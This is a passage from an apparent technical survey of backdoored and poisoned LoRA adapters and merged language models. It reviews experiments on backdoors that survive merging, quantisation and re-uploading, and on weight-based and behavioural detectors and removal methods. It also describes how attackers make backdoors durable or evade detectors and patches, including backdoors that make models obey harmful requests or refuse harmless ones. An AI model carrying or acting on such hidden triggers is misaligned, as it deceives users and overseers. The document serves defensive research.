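|---|---|---|
| All | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Half | over 99.9% | 50% |
| A quarter | 73% | 5% |
| An eighth | 8% | 1% |
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Testing before merging would show almost no difference between these two backdoors, yet at a quarter strength one still usually works and the other hardly ever does. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a paper on defences, gives some support to the assumption of a proportional push. It reports that blending the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same parent roughly blends their internal activity at each layer.

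*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a user lowers the strength of a poisoned adapter. Unusually, the paper's backdoors stay inactive until someone quantises the base model. The table gives average attack success over five quantisation methods.

| Adapter's advertised task | Full strength | Three quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
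| Filtering unsafe content | 75.3% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| Judging the tone of financial news | 98.5% | 68.3% | 29.7% |
| Choosing which software function to call | 94.4% | 22.7% | 0.2% |

With the adapters at half strength, all three backdoors succeeded far less than half as often as at full strength. The content filter and the function chooser still did their ordinary work well, but the financial adapter's score on ordinary text fell from 87.5 to 65.7 out of 100. The test did not include the other adapters that a real merge would add.

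### One backdoor merged into many adapters

In their 2025 tests of ready-made backdoors, Liu and colleagues trained an adapter that had a backdoor but no useful skill. They trained it once, then merged it into finished adapters for commonsense questions, coding and medical questions. They used three backdoors, which made the model obey harmful requests, insult the user or refuse harmless requests.

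In the simple version, the backdoor adapter changes the same kinds of matrices as the task adapter. In the feed-forward version, it changes only the feed-forward layers. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the three backdoors and five layouts (choices of which matrices the task adapter changes).

| Method | Commonsense: task score | Commonsense: attack success | Coding: task score | Coding: attack success | Medical: task score | Medical: attack success |
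|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task adapter | 87.5% | not given | 43.7% | not given | 65.0% | not given |
| New adapter trained on both datasets | 87.4% | 99.7% | 16.9% | 100% | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| Simple merge | 85.9% | 55.3% | 18.6% | 96.4% | 60.2% | 84.8% |
| Feed-forward merge | 84.8% | 95.8% | 34.9% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 98.0% |

The base model alone scored 70.4% on the commonsense tasks, so the feed-forward merge kept about five sixths of the task adapter's benefit there. Coding performance fell more, by almost nine points, which an attentive user might notice.

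The 55% for simple merging combines very uneven results. When the task adapter changed only the query and value matrices of the attention layers, the backdoor for obeying harmful requests succeeded 100% of the time, while the other two succeeded 11% and 14.5% of the time. When it changed only the query and key matrices, the harmful-request backdoor again succeeded 100% of the time, but the other two each succeeded 1% of the time.

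Liu and colleagues give no attack rates for the clean task adapters, so part of that 100% may not come from the backdoor. A later test in Li and colleagues' 2026 survey shows why those rates matter. They repeated the feed-forward merge on two smaller models and counted refusals of 99 harmful prompts. The Llama model refused at most 2% of them even before the merge, so the test could show almost nothing about the backdoor's effect on it. The Qwen model's refusals fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while its task accuracy changed by about one percentage point.

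The feed-forward merge's task score also varied by layout. The commonsense score stayed at about 87% in four of the five layouts. In the fifth, where the task adapter changed only the query and key matrices, it fell to 75.9%, mostly because one backdoor reduced it to 57.6%. Without that combination of layout and backdoor, the merge's average task score would be 86.8%.

### Why the feed-forward layers matter

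Liu and colleagues chose the feed-forward layers after testing a backdoor adapter that changed every kind of matrix and removing parts of it. Removing the feed-forward part cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, while removing any one kind of attention matrix made no difference. Most of the backdoor's effect also came from the feed-forward layers in their 2024 experiments and in Lelle's.

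If the task adapter changes only attention matrices, a feed-forward backdoor has no matrix in common with it. The merged model then has

W(attention) + S and W(feed-forward) + D

so neither update dilutes the other and no cross terms arise. The two can still interfere, because each layer passes its output to the next. In Liu and colleagues' count, however, 558 of 796 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed both attention and feed-forward matrices, so most merges on this model would overlap. In the experiments with such adapters, the backdoors still succeeded 95% of the time and the task score was 87.1%.

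Liu and colleagues also varied the weights of the two adapters. Halving both weights in the feed-forward merge lowered attack success from 91.4% to 66.6% and slightly raised the task score. Giving the backdoor one and a half times the weight of the task adapter also lowered attack success, to 71.0%, and cut the task score from 84.9% to 70.6%. A larger share of poison in a merge doesn't always make the backdoor more reliable, because it can also disrupt the model's ordinary behaviour. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

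### A dispute over the useful skill

Dong and colleagues had also added a backdoor adapter to finished adapters, and found little loss on general tests such as MMLU. Liu and colleagues doubt that this works for specialised adapters. They point out that Dong and colleagues trained the backdoor on general instructions and merged it into adapters for following general instructions, so the two were more closely related than Dong and colleagues claimed. MMLU also doesn't measure the skill someone would download a specialised adapter for.

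Liu and colleagues applied their version of Dong and colleagues' method to the same tasks. On Llama, it kept less of the skill than the feed-forward merge, scoring 80.9% against 84.8% on commonsense questions and 27.4% against 34.9% on coding. The gap was widest in a test of playing a television character, where the clean adapter scored 26.8, the feed-forward merge 26.2 and the version of Dong and colleagues' method 6.1.

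The commonsense result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the gap comes from task adapters that change only the query and key matrices, where the rival method scored 59.8% and the feed-forward merge scored 75.9%. Across the other four layouts, the rival method averaged 86.2% and the feed-forward merge averaged 87.1%. By Liu and colleagues' count, at most 7 of the 796 Llama adapters could have the query-and-key-only layout.

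The ranking reversed on Mistral-7B, where the rival method kept more of the skill in all three areas. It scored 30.1% against 19.7% on coding, for example, although its backdoors were less reliable on commonsense questions. On a larger Qwen model, a variant of the feed-forward merge was about 15 points better on coding but no better on medical questions. The less damaging method therefore depends on the base model, the task and the layout.

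### When the user does the merging

An attacker can also upload one poisoned adapter and leave the merging to someone else. In their 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B by merging a maths adapter with a coding adapter, one of which was poisoned. They used the same brand and sentiment backdoors as in their tests on Llama-2-chat.

| Adapters | Answers naming the brand | Positivity about the politician (lower means a stronger backdoor) |
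|---|---|---|
| Clean maths and clean coding | 0% | 78.3 |
| Poisoned maths alone | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Poisoned maths and clean coding | 80% | 45.4 |
| Poisoned coding alone | 85% | 29.7 |
| Poisoned coding and clean maths | 55% | 60.0 |

(The paper's text gives 90% instead of 80% for the poisoned maths adapter. That figure belongs to another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues merged a backdoor adapter with no skill into the clean maths adapter.)

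All the merged versions were better than the base model at both maths and coding, so the user would have got what they wanted. The backdoors became weaker, more likely because of interference from the clean adapter or the cross terms than because of dilution. If the software followed the printed formula, both adapters had full weight, which rules out dilution. With about 40 test questions, the drop from 92.5% to 80% is five answers and could be chance, but the drop from 85% to 55% probably isn't.

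Liu and colleagues then tried merging as a defence. They trained an adapter on harmless answers to questions containing the trigger and merged it with the poisoned maths adapter. The brand rate fell from 92.5% to 75%, and positivity rose from 31.8 to 48.0, with no loss of maths accuracy. Doubling the training data weakened the backdoors further but didn't remove them. The defender had to know the trigger, but someone who downloads an unfamiliar adapter normally doesn't.

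In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested a general safety adapter that requires no such knowledge. It only lowered attack success from 99.6% to 90.6% on the medical adapter and to 98.5% on the coding adapter.

Testing each adapter before a merge isn't enough either, because *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) showed that adapters that pass review individually can be harmful together.

### Whether merging hub adapters pays

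None of these experiments measured how often people merge adapters from hubs. Merging takes little skill because PEFT has a built-in function for it, and some people publish the results, since OWASP mentions merged models in public rankings.

The evidence is better on whether merging is worthwhile. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 user-made adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Hugging Face. They tested merges on 62 tasks, with 100 training examples per task. Adaptive merging uses these examples to tune the weight of each adapter.

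| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 46.7% |
| Plain average of 30 random hub adapters | 49.6% |
| New adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7% |
| Best adaptive merge of the new adapter with hub adapters | 67.5% |
| Adaptive merge of the new adapter with adapters full of random numbers | 67.2% |

Merging hub adapters clearly improved on the base model when software tuned the merging weights. But the examples needed for tuning could also be used to train a new adapter, which captured most of the gain. Adding hub adapters to the new one raised its score by 1.8 points, and adding random numbers instead raised it almost as much. Liu, Je and colleagues suggest that merging mainly keeps the new adapter from fitting its few examples too closely. Merging helped more when they supplied adapters made for closely related tasks, but they rarely found such close matches among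 public adapters.

A user with training examples therefore gains little from strangers' adapters in return for the risk. If one hub adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, a random selection of 30 would include at least one poisoned adapter about 3% of the time (1 − 0.999³⁰). At one in 100, the chance would be 26%. These rates are hypothetical, and a poisoned adapter's backdoor might not survive the merge. The tuned merges gave the new adapter much more weight than any of the others, so a backdoor in a hub adapter would usually be heavily diluted.

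The study is less informative about people who merge adapters without any training examples, perhaps to combine two fictional characters or drawing styles. They may have no accuracy score and may accept a result because they like it. Ordinary mistakes can also affect such merges. For example, *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) traced distorted measurements to an adapter for the wrong version of Llama.

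### Backdoors in merged full models

People also merge complete fine-tuned models by adding up their differences from a common parent model. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them poisoned. An ordinary backdoor that worked 100% of the time before the merge never worked afterwards with any of four merging methods. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92% to 100% of the time.

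The complete loss of the ordinary backdoor seems to conflict with the 80% in Liu and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The merging weights are a likely explanation, since each model here had a weight of about a third, while the formula in the 2024 paper gives both adapters full weight. The models and backdoors also differed.

Yuan and colleagues made their backdoor more durable by enlarging its part of the weights. On one task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, enlarging that part by another fifth raised attack success from 55.6% to 99.6%. Without any enlargement, the backdoor never worked on prompts from this task but always worked on prompts from the other two. A merged model can therefore seem clean on one kind of question and still have a working backdoor on another.

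The enlarged backdoor survived merges of two to six models, as well as a merge with two public maths models, one of them from NVIDIA. But enlarging a backdoor can also reduce accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues adapted an older attack from image models, a moderate enlargement left almost no backdoor after the merge. A larger one made the attack succeed 100% of the time but cut accuracy at detecting hate speech from 85.8% to 60.8%.

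In the main experiments, the backdoor only had to produce one fixed word. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) also describes tests of a backdoor that produces harmful answers instead. It still worked in some merges of two models, but its success rate fell sharply under several merging methods when there were three. Yuan and colleagues' high success rates may therefore not apply to more complicated behaviour.

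Image classifiers show a similarly steep response. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated a backdoor by subtracting a clean model's weights from a poisoned model's, then added the difference back at various strengths. Attack success rose sharply with strength, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. They also found that one backdoor can strengthen another, especially when both have the same task and the same unwanted result. Two poisoned models in one merge could therefore be more dangerous than either alone, even though each has a smaller share.

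### One adapter through a chain of re-uploads

Suppose a hobbyist merges the poisoned recipe adapter, S + D, with a French adapter F at equal weights, and folds the result into the base model. The new full model has the weights

W₁ = W + ½S + ½D + ½F

The hobbyist then quantises it, which adds a rounding error E, and uploads it under a new name. Another user converts the rounded weights back to ordinary numbers and averages them with a different fine-tuned model, W + G. The result is

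W₂ = W + ¼S + ¼D + ¼F + ½G + ½E

The researchers' evidence covers these steps separately and to different degrees.

| Step | Backdoor's share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Merge with a clean adapter | ½ | Tests with two language models' adapters at full weight, but few at half |
| Fold into the base model | ½ | Follows from the algebra |
| Quantise | ½, plus rounding error | Tests of other kinds of backdoor |
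| Upload again | ½, plus rounding error | Copying a file doesn't change its numbers |
| Merge with another full model | ¼ | Tests of merged models, without the earlier steps |

Folding is the most predictable change because it leaves the output the same apart from small rounding differences. Lelle assumes the victim will fold the poisoned adapter into its declared base before using it.

The effect of quantising after folding is harder to predict. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared it with quantising only the base model and keeping the adapter separate. Folding first lowered average attack success from 75.3% to 53.8% for the content filter, from 98.5% to 42.7% for the financial adapter and from 94.4% to 62.6% for the function chooser. Individual results ranged from 1.6% to 98.4%, depending on the adapter and the quantisation method. These backdoors need quantisation to become active, so testing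 a model before quantising it can miss them. For the same reason, the drops in attack success may not apply to the rhubarb backdoor.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) covers ordinary backdoors in full models that process both images and text. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time after quantisation rounded each weight to 4 bits, but not after rounding to 8 bits. In general, quantisation either left the backdoors working or ruined the models' ordinary performance. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that whether an attack persists depends on the quantisation method and the type of model as well as the number of bits.

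Chen and colleagues call the survival of a backdoor through merging and remixing "viral propagation". None of these experiments followed one backdoor through the whole chain. Multiplying the success rates from separate steps would not give the overall rate, because attack success doesn't shrink in proportion to the update. In the earlier invented example, after two equal-weight merges the strong backdoor works 73% of the time and the weak one 5%, before accounting for rounding or the other models. The final model's page may not mention the recipe adapter, which would make a recall difficult.

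## Experiments on detecting and removing backdoors in adapters

Once copies and merges of a poisoned adapter have spread, a recall may not reach them all, so it helps to find the backdoor before people download the file. A tester can examine the adapter's weights without running any model, or load the adapter and observe how the model behaves. (The malware scanners that hubs already run look for harmful code, which is a different problem.)

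For a hub with very many files, checking weights takes much less work than checking behaviour. Lelle tried both approaches on the poisoned security filters. The weight check took less than a second per adapter on one processor core, so 100,000 adapters would take about 28 hours. The behavioural check put each of 21 texts in front of 60 prompts, so it needed 1,260 answers per adapter and would need 126 million for 100,000 adapters. The tester also has to load the right base model and know what the adapter is for. However, a behavioural check can show what the adapter does, while a weight check only shows that its weights are unusual.

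### A classifier trained on adapter weights

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. Their tool, PEFTGuard, multiplies each B by its A, so that adapters of any rank give matrices of the same shape. It then stacks the updates to the query and value matrices of every attention layer. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, or just over a billion numbers. The network condenses these numbers and uses the result to classify the adapter.

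Sun and colleagues made 13,300 adapters for training and testing detectors. The adapters covered film reviews, news, question answering and general instructions. For the poisoned adapters, 5% of the training data was poisoned. On Llama-2-7B, the detector PEFTGuard classified 98.3% to 100% of the test adapters correctly in each of 11 combinations of task and attack. An older detector, which examines a model's internal activity, classified 51% of the adapters for general instructions correctly, about the same as guessing.

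The classifier works only for base models whose matrices have the same dimensions as those it was trained on. Supporting another size requires a new collection of clean and poisoned adapters, although 100 were enough for 97% accuracy in one test. The test adapters also came from the same production process as the training adapters. Adapters on a hub come from thousands of people with different data and habits, so a clean one could look unusual.

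A test on AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training, shows that a detector can fail on unfamiliar adapters. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters got 50% of the AdaLoRA ones right. It rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one, so its scores still separated the two groups completely. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters got 100% right.

### Twenty numbers instead of a billion

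In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarise each adapter in 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. Four of the five statistics come from the update's singular values, the strengths σ of its read-and-write pairs. The idea is that a backdoor linking one trigger to one response needs little more than a single pair, which may then dominate the update.

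Here are two invented updates of rank 4:

| | Evenly spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
| Largest value | 4 | 7 |
| Overall size (root of the sum of squares) | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Largest value's share of the total | 40% | 70% |
| Entropy (higher means more evenly spread) | 1.28 | 0.94 |

The entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the i-th value's share of the total. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, measures how far a few entries of the update stand out from the rest. The detector multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and flags the adapter if the sum is above a threshold.

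Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to set up the detector and another 50 of each to test it. None of the three detectors misclassified any test adapters. However, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters would still have about an 8% chance of flagging none in a sample of only 50.

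The task was also easier than screening adapters on a hub would be. The test adapters had the same two triggers as the adapters used to set up the detector. As the paper describes them, the adapters changed only the attention matrices of layer 21, which are the ones the detector examines. Most of the public adapters that Liu and colleagues counted also change the feed-forward layers, so a detector for a hub would have to cover those too.

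On Llama, the backdoor's output could sometimes be read from the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output direction of one matrix and listed the 20 words most strongly associated with it. The backdoor's output word never appeared in the lists for clean adapters. With 5% poisoned data it ranked about fifth on average, but with 1% it was usually missing from the list.

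### Why a detector may not work on another base model

Lelle's weight check uses the size of each update. For a matrix with d rows and k columns,

s = ‖ΔW‖ / √(dk)

where ‖ΔW‖ is the root of the sum of the squared entries, so s is roughly the size of a typical entry. The detector calculates s for every matrix in the adapter and then takes the standard deviation, which shows how unevenly the changes are distributed over the matrices.

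On the smaller Qwen model, all 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean score. Adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 poisoned examples also scored above the clean range, although their backdoors did not work. The statistic may therefore respond to the contradictory labels in the poisoned data rather than to a working backdoor. A hub might still want to know about failed attempts, but the score doesn't show how dangerous an adapter is.

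The next table gives the AUC, the chance that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUC, unevenness of update sizes | AUC, average update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

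On the larger Qwen model, changing the random seed altered the score more than poisoning did, and none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. On Llama, a different statistic separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. This is weak evidence because Lelle tried many statistics, and a meaningless one would separate three adapters from three others, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

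The threshold also depended on rank. On the same Qwen model, the rank-16 threshold missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. This is easy to fix because the configuration file gives the rank.

The two weight studies disagree about what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentrated singular values were a better sign than the size of the update. Lelle found the opposite, with most measures of concentration doing little better than guessing, and concludes that backdoors don't occupy a few dominant directions. That conclusion is too strong, because in Lelle's own results the feed-forward updates of poisoned adapters had lower entropy (AUC 0.92), which is a sign of concentration. The studies also tested different backdoors, in adapters that changed different parts of the network. In the first study, the backdoor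 made the model print a fixed word, while Lelle's changed a verdict.

### Testing behaviour without knowing the trigger

Lelle's behavioural detector measures how often each of the 21 texts makes the filter pass an attack as harmless. It then calculates the average rate and the gap between that average and the most effective text's rate. A large gap means that one text has an unusual effect, and a high average means that many do.

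On the 34 adapters for the smaller Qwen model, either number perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, even when the texts did not include the trigger itself. But five of the remaining texts resembled the trigger. Without those five, the detector caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on which number it used, with no false alarms.

The thresholds also worked unchanged on other base models. They correctly classified six poisoned adapters and one clean adapter on the larger Qwen model, and three poisoned adapters and one clean adapter on Llama. These results are more promising than the weight results, but they include only two clean adapters. The success on Llama was also partly luck, because several test texts happened to start with the preposition that triggered the backdoor there.

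The detector did much worse with the longer trigger made of ordinary words. When no test text resembled that trigger, the gap was 0.019 to 0.031 for three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap couldn't distinguish them. The original texts' threshold of 0.025 would have wrongly flagged the clean adapter. The average did somewhat better, clearly flagging two of the three poisoned adapters. To detect the rhubarb backdoor, a tester would have to think of rhubarb, or of something the model treats as similar.

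### What a test means for an adapter that moves

The behavioural thresholds carried over to new adapters that Lelle had trained on each base model, but a test result for one adapter may not hold when that adapter is moved to another base model. Liu and colleagues' poisoned coding adapter rarely named the brand on Llama-2-chat, so someone who tested it there with a few prompts could easily have missed a backdoor that worked well on Llama-2. A behavioural test applies to one combination of adapter, base model and strength, so a hub would need to test an adapter on every base model that people are likely to use with it.

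By contrast, a correct warning from a weight check remains useful when a user loads the adapter on another model, because the numbers in the file don't change. But the hub needs a threshold to give a warning, and the right threshold depends on the base model the adapter was trained on. The hub usually knows which model that was only from the uploader's declaration, which may be wrong.

Merging and converting adapters makes backdoors harder to detect because both produce new updates with different sizes and singular values. A threshold set for freshly trained adapters, or a classifier trained on them, should not be expected to work on the results. If an adapter has been folded into a full model, a tester can recover the combined update by subtracting the original base model, but only if the tester knows which base model was used.

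### Unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

High accuracy on familiar attacks does not reliably predict accuracy on new ones. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on adapters with one of four kinds of backdoor and tested it on the other three. Its accuracy was 50% to 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 95% in the other. In many of the failures, poisoned adapters still tended to score higher than clean ones, so the threshold for flagging an adapter was part of the problem. Training on three kinds together, with a modified method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. More varied training data therefore seems to help, but all four attacks were already well known.

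An attacker who has a copy of the detector can check an adapter before uploading it. Sun and colleagues tested attackers who could also adjust an adapter's weights to mislead the classifier. In one test, about 65% of the adjusted adapters escaped detection, ordinary accuracy stayed at 97%, and the backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average. In another, all of them escaped with ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, though average attack success fell to 46%. These results are less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that attackers give up a lot to escape detection, which it bases on the damage that strong adjustments did to the adapter. The attackers had the same training data as the defender, which they would not have if a hub kept its detector private.

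Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detector, and leave informed attackers to future work.

### Why most flagged adapters would be clean

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose a hub has a million adapters and one in 10,000 is poisoned. A detector that catches 99% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag 99 poisoned adapters and 9,999 clean ones.

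| | Adapters | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged adapters are poisoned, or about one in 100. The detector still reduces the number of files that need a closer look by 99%, and an adapter that passes has about a one in a million chance of being poisoned. But a hub that deleted every flagged file would remove about 100 harmless adapters for each poisoned one.

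The hub could run a weight check that takes little compute on every adapter, then a behavioural test on those flagged. If the second test were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 98 poisoned and 100 clean adapters would still be flagged. Independence is doubtful, since an unusual but harmless adapter might fail both tests. A publisher's signature could help investigators contact the right person about a flagged adapter, but it wouldn't show whether the adapter has a backdoor.

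A detector that tests each file once would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 for half of the files it flags to be poisoned. Researchers would have to test about 30,000 clean adapters without a false alarm to show that rate with reasonable confidence. The spectral detectors were each tested on 50 clean adapters, and Lelle's weight check was tested on four for the smaller Qwen model, so neither study can show whether a detector is accurate enough for a large hub.

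### Blocking the trigger or weakening the adapter

A flagged adapter may well be clean, so its user might prefer to keep it and make it safer to use. One option is to reject suspicious inputs while the model runs. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that monitors the r numbers Ax that each matrix A produces from its input x. In about 5% of the places where an adapter attaches to the model, these numbers stay steady on clean inputs but jump when the trigger appears. In standard tests, the detector rejected 98.49% of triggered inputs and few clean ones. It leaves the adapter unchanged and has to check every request, so it suits the operator of a model better than a hub.

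Sun and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor from a film-review adapter, using 5,000 clean reviews:

| Method | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Further training on clean reviews | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |

Fine-mixing combines the adapted weights with those of the original base model, then trains the result on clean data. If the mixing is a plain average with share c for the adapted model, it gives

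(1 − c)W + c(W + ΔW) = W + cΔW

This is the same as lowering the adapter's strength, which can weaken a backdoor much more than the skill. The clean training can then restore some of the lost skill. The remaining 7.2% is close to the 4.6% measured without an attack.

### How LoRA-Patch works

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method for users who trust their base model but not the adapter. The method relies on an earlier finding that a particular direction in a chat model's internal activity is closely linked to refusing requests. It works without the trigger or any poisoned examples.

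A defender first runs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, such as school maths questions, through the base model. At each layer, the refusal direction is

r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless ones

The defender repeats this with the adapter loaded and compares the two directions. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a clean adapter turned the direction moderately, and five poisoned adapters turned it much more.

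The next step is to calculate a correction for each of the last eight layers. Let b be the trusted model's direction and c the direction with the adapter, both scaled to length 1. The part of c that doesn't lie along b is

o = c − (bᵀc)b

With ô as o scaled to length 1, the patch changes the activity h of the running model to

h' = h + 1.1b + 0.6ô

The patch mainly pushes the model towards refusing in the way the trusted model does, and partly adjusts this push to the adapted model. It does not change the adapter or base model files. The push is the same size for every input, however far the adapter rotated the refusal direction, so a clean adapter gets as large a correction as a poisoned one.

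Huo and colleagues tested five attacks that make a model obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table gives averages before and after the patch.

| Base model | Maths adapters: attack success | Maths adapters: accuracy | Commonsense adapters: attack success | Commonsense adapters: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% → 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% | 73.5% → 42.0% | 82.4% → 82.5% |
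| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% → 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% | 75.4% → 60.4% | 79.7% → 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% | 78.6% → 71.1% | 80.2% → 79.9% |

The patch roughly halved attack success on the Llama maths adapters and lowered their accuracy by one or two points. It was less effective on Mistral, and it did little on Mistral's commonsense adapters. Calculating a patch took about 15 seconds. Clean maths adapters lost at most 1.7 points of accuracy, so a user could apply the patch without first deciding whether an adapter is poisoned.

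Average attack success on Llama-3-8B fell to about 23% when the harmless requests were general instructions, compared with 39% when they were maths questions. Maths accuracy was also slightly higher with general instructions, so the main results may understate what the method can do. The choice of layers mattered more, since patching all layers, or only the middle ones, reduced maths accuracy to zero.

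Further training on clean data, which worked well for Sun and colleagues, had no effect here. Average attack success on Llama-3-8B was 78.4% afterwards. This is probably because the clean data were maths questions, which have little in common with harmful requests and so rarely activate the backdoor. In the film-review test, the trigger was a sentence about watching a film, and the clean reviews probably contained many similar sentences.

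An attacker can also make poisoned adapters more resistant to LoRA-Patch. When Huo and colleagues trained poisoned adapters to keep the refusal direction closer to the base model's, the patch lowered average attack success from 79% to 62%, compared with a drop from 79% to 35% for ordinary poisoned adapters in the same test.

The patch can be expected to work only on backdoors that involve harmful requests. A model would not normally refuse to recommend a made-up brand of custard, so a push towards refusal should do little to stop it from doing so. Each patch is also calculated for one adapter on one base model, so a user who moves the adapter to another base model has to calculate a new one. A base model that was never trained to refuse may not provide a useful direction.

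### Whether a removed backdoor can return

Other methods edit the adapter's weights directly. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) add polite phrases, such as thanks, to ordinary prompts and measure how each part of the adapter's output changes. They take the direction u, of length 1, in which it changes most, and remove it from B:

B' = B − u(uᵀB)

A polite phrase can reveal a backdoor because B amplifies its strongest direction most, so many different additions to a prompt point to nearly the same u. If the backdoor also uses that direction, removing the direction disables the backdoor, even if no one knows the trigger. In the main test, attack success fell from 60.4% to zero. The method should fail if a backdoor is spread evenly over many directions, and Fu and Gao found one model where this limit applied.

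Fu and Gao then trained the repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success returned to between 92% and 100% for most of the removal methods they tested, including LoRA-Patch. They conclude that such methods suppress a backdoor without erasing it.

This result matters less for people who only use the adapter than for those who train strangers' adapters further on public data, which may contain a few poisoned examples. Restoring the backdoor requires poisoned examples, and two passes through the same five were enough to put it into a clean base model. What remains in the adapter makes the backdoor quicker to restore, but it isn't necessary.

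Fu and Gao also propose a more thorough method, which removes several directions from both sides of the update and replaces them with directions from a clean adapter. In their larger test, the backdoor worked 0% of the time after one pass and 43% after two. The replacement directions also protected ordinary performance. The model's perplexity on ordinary text was 6.5 with them and 23.3 without them.

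### Training a clean adapter on a poisoned model

Someone may also train a clean adapter on a full model after an earlier user has merged a poisoned adapter into it. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied a related case, where the attacker poisons the base model itself. LoRA training on clean data often leaves the backdoor working, while training all the weights can partly overwrite it. Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of LoRA's updates matter more here than their low rank, which is the usual explanation.

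They analyse a simple classifier in which the backdoor pushes a triggered input towards the wrong label and the new adapter pushes it towards the right one. The adapter wins if its scaling factor s satisfies

s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base matrix and the adapter's update. The number ρ_bd describes how strongly the base matrix favours the wrong label when the trigger is present, and ρ_eff how well the adapter's update supports the right one despite the trigger. If the two ρ values are equal and the base matrix's largest singular value is 50 times the adapter's, the adapter has to be scaled up 50 times. (The paper's stated assumption only gives a minimum for the backdoor's push, but the result requires ρ_bd to describe its actual size or a maximum.)

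In the models that Luong and Chen measured, the adapters' largest singular values were far smaller than the base model's. The adapters also had little to learn. One poisoned model already classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any training on them, which left few errors to drive a strong update. Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, randomly switches off parts of the base model during training so that the adapter has to learn more. It also discourages updates along the base model's main directions and strengthens the update after training. They report that RoRA substantially reduces attack success and maintains ordinary accuracy.

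A backdoor from a folded adapter may be easier to outweigh. Its part of the weights, D, is only about as strong as any other adapter's update, so a new adapter wouldn't need to match the base model's largest singular values. Getting the new update to point in the right direction would be harder, since clean training data rarely contains the trigger. Luong and Chen did not test this case.

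## What has been measured and found on public hubs

In the experiments described so far, researchers made the adapters themselves and so knew which ones were poisoned. Nobody knows this about the files on a hub, so studies of hubs instead measure how many adapters there are, which base models they name, how models descend from one another and which files contain malware. These measurements help estimate how far a poisoned adapter could spread and whether anyone would notice it. Almost all come from Hugging Face, and none covers Civitai, where many people share adapters for image models.

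### How many adapters there are

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. A repository is one upload with all its files. That is about three quarters more than the 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Düzgün's count includes models of every kind.

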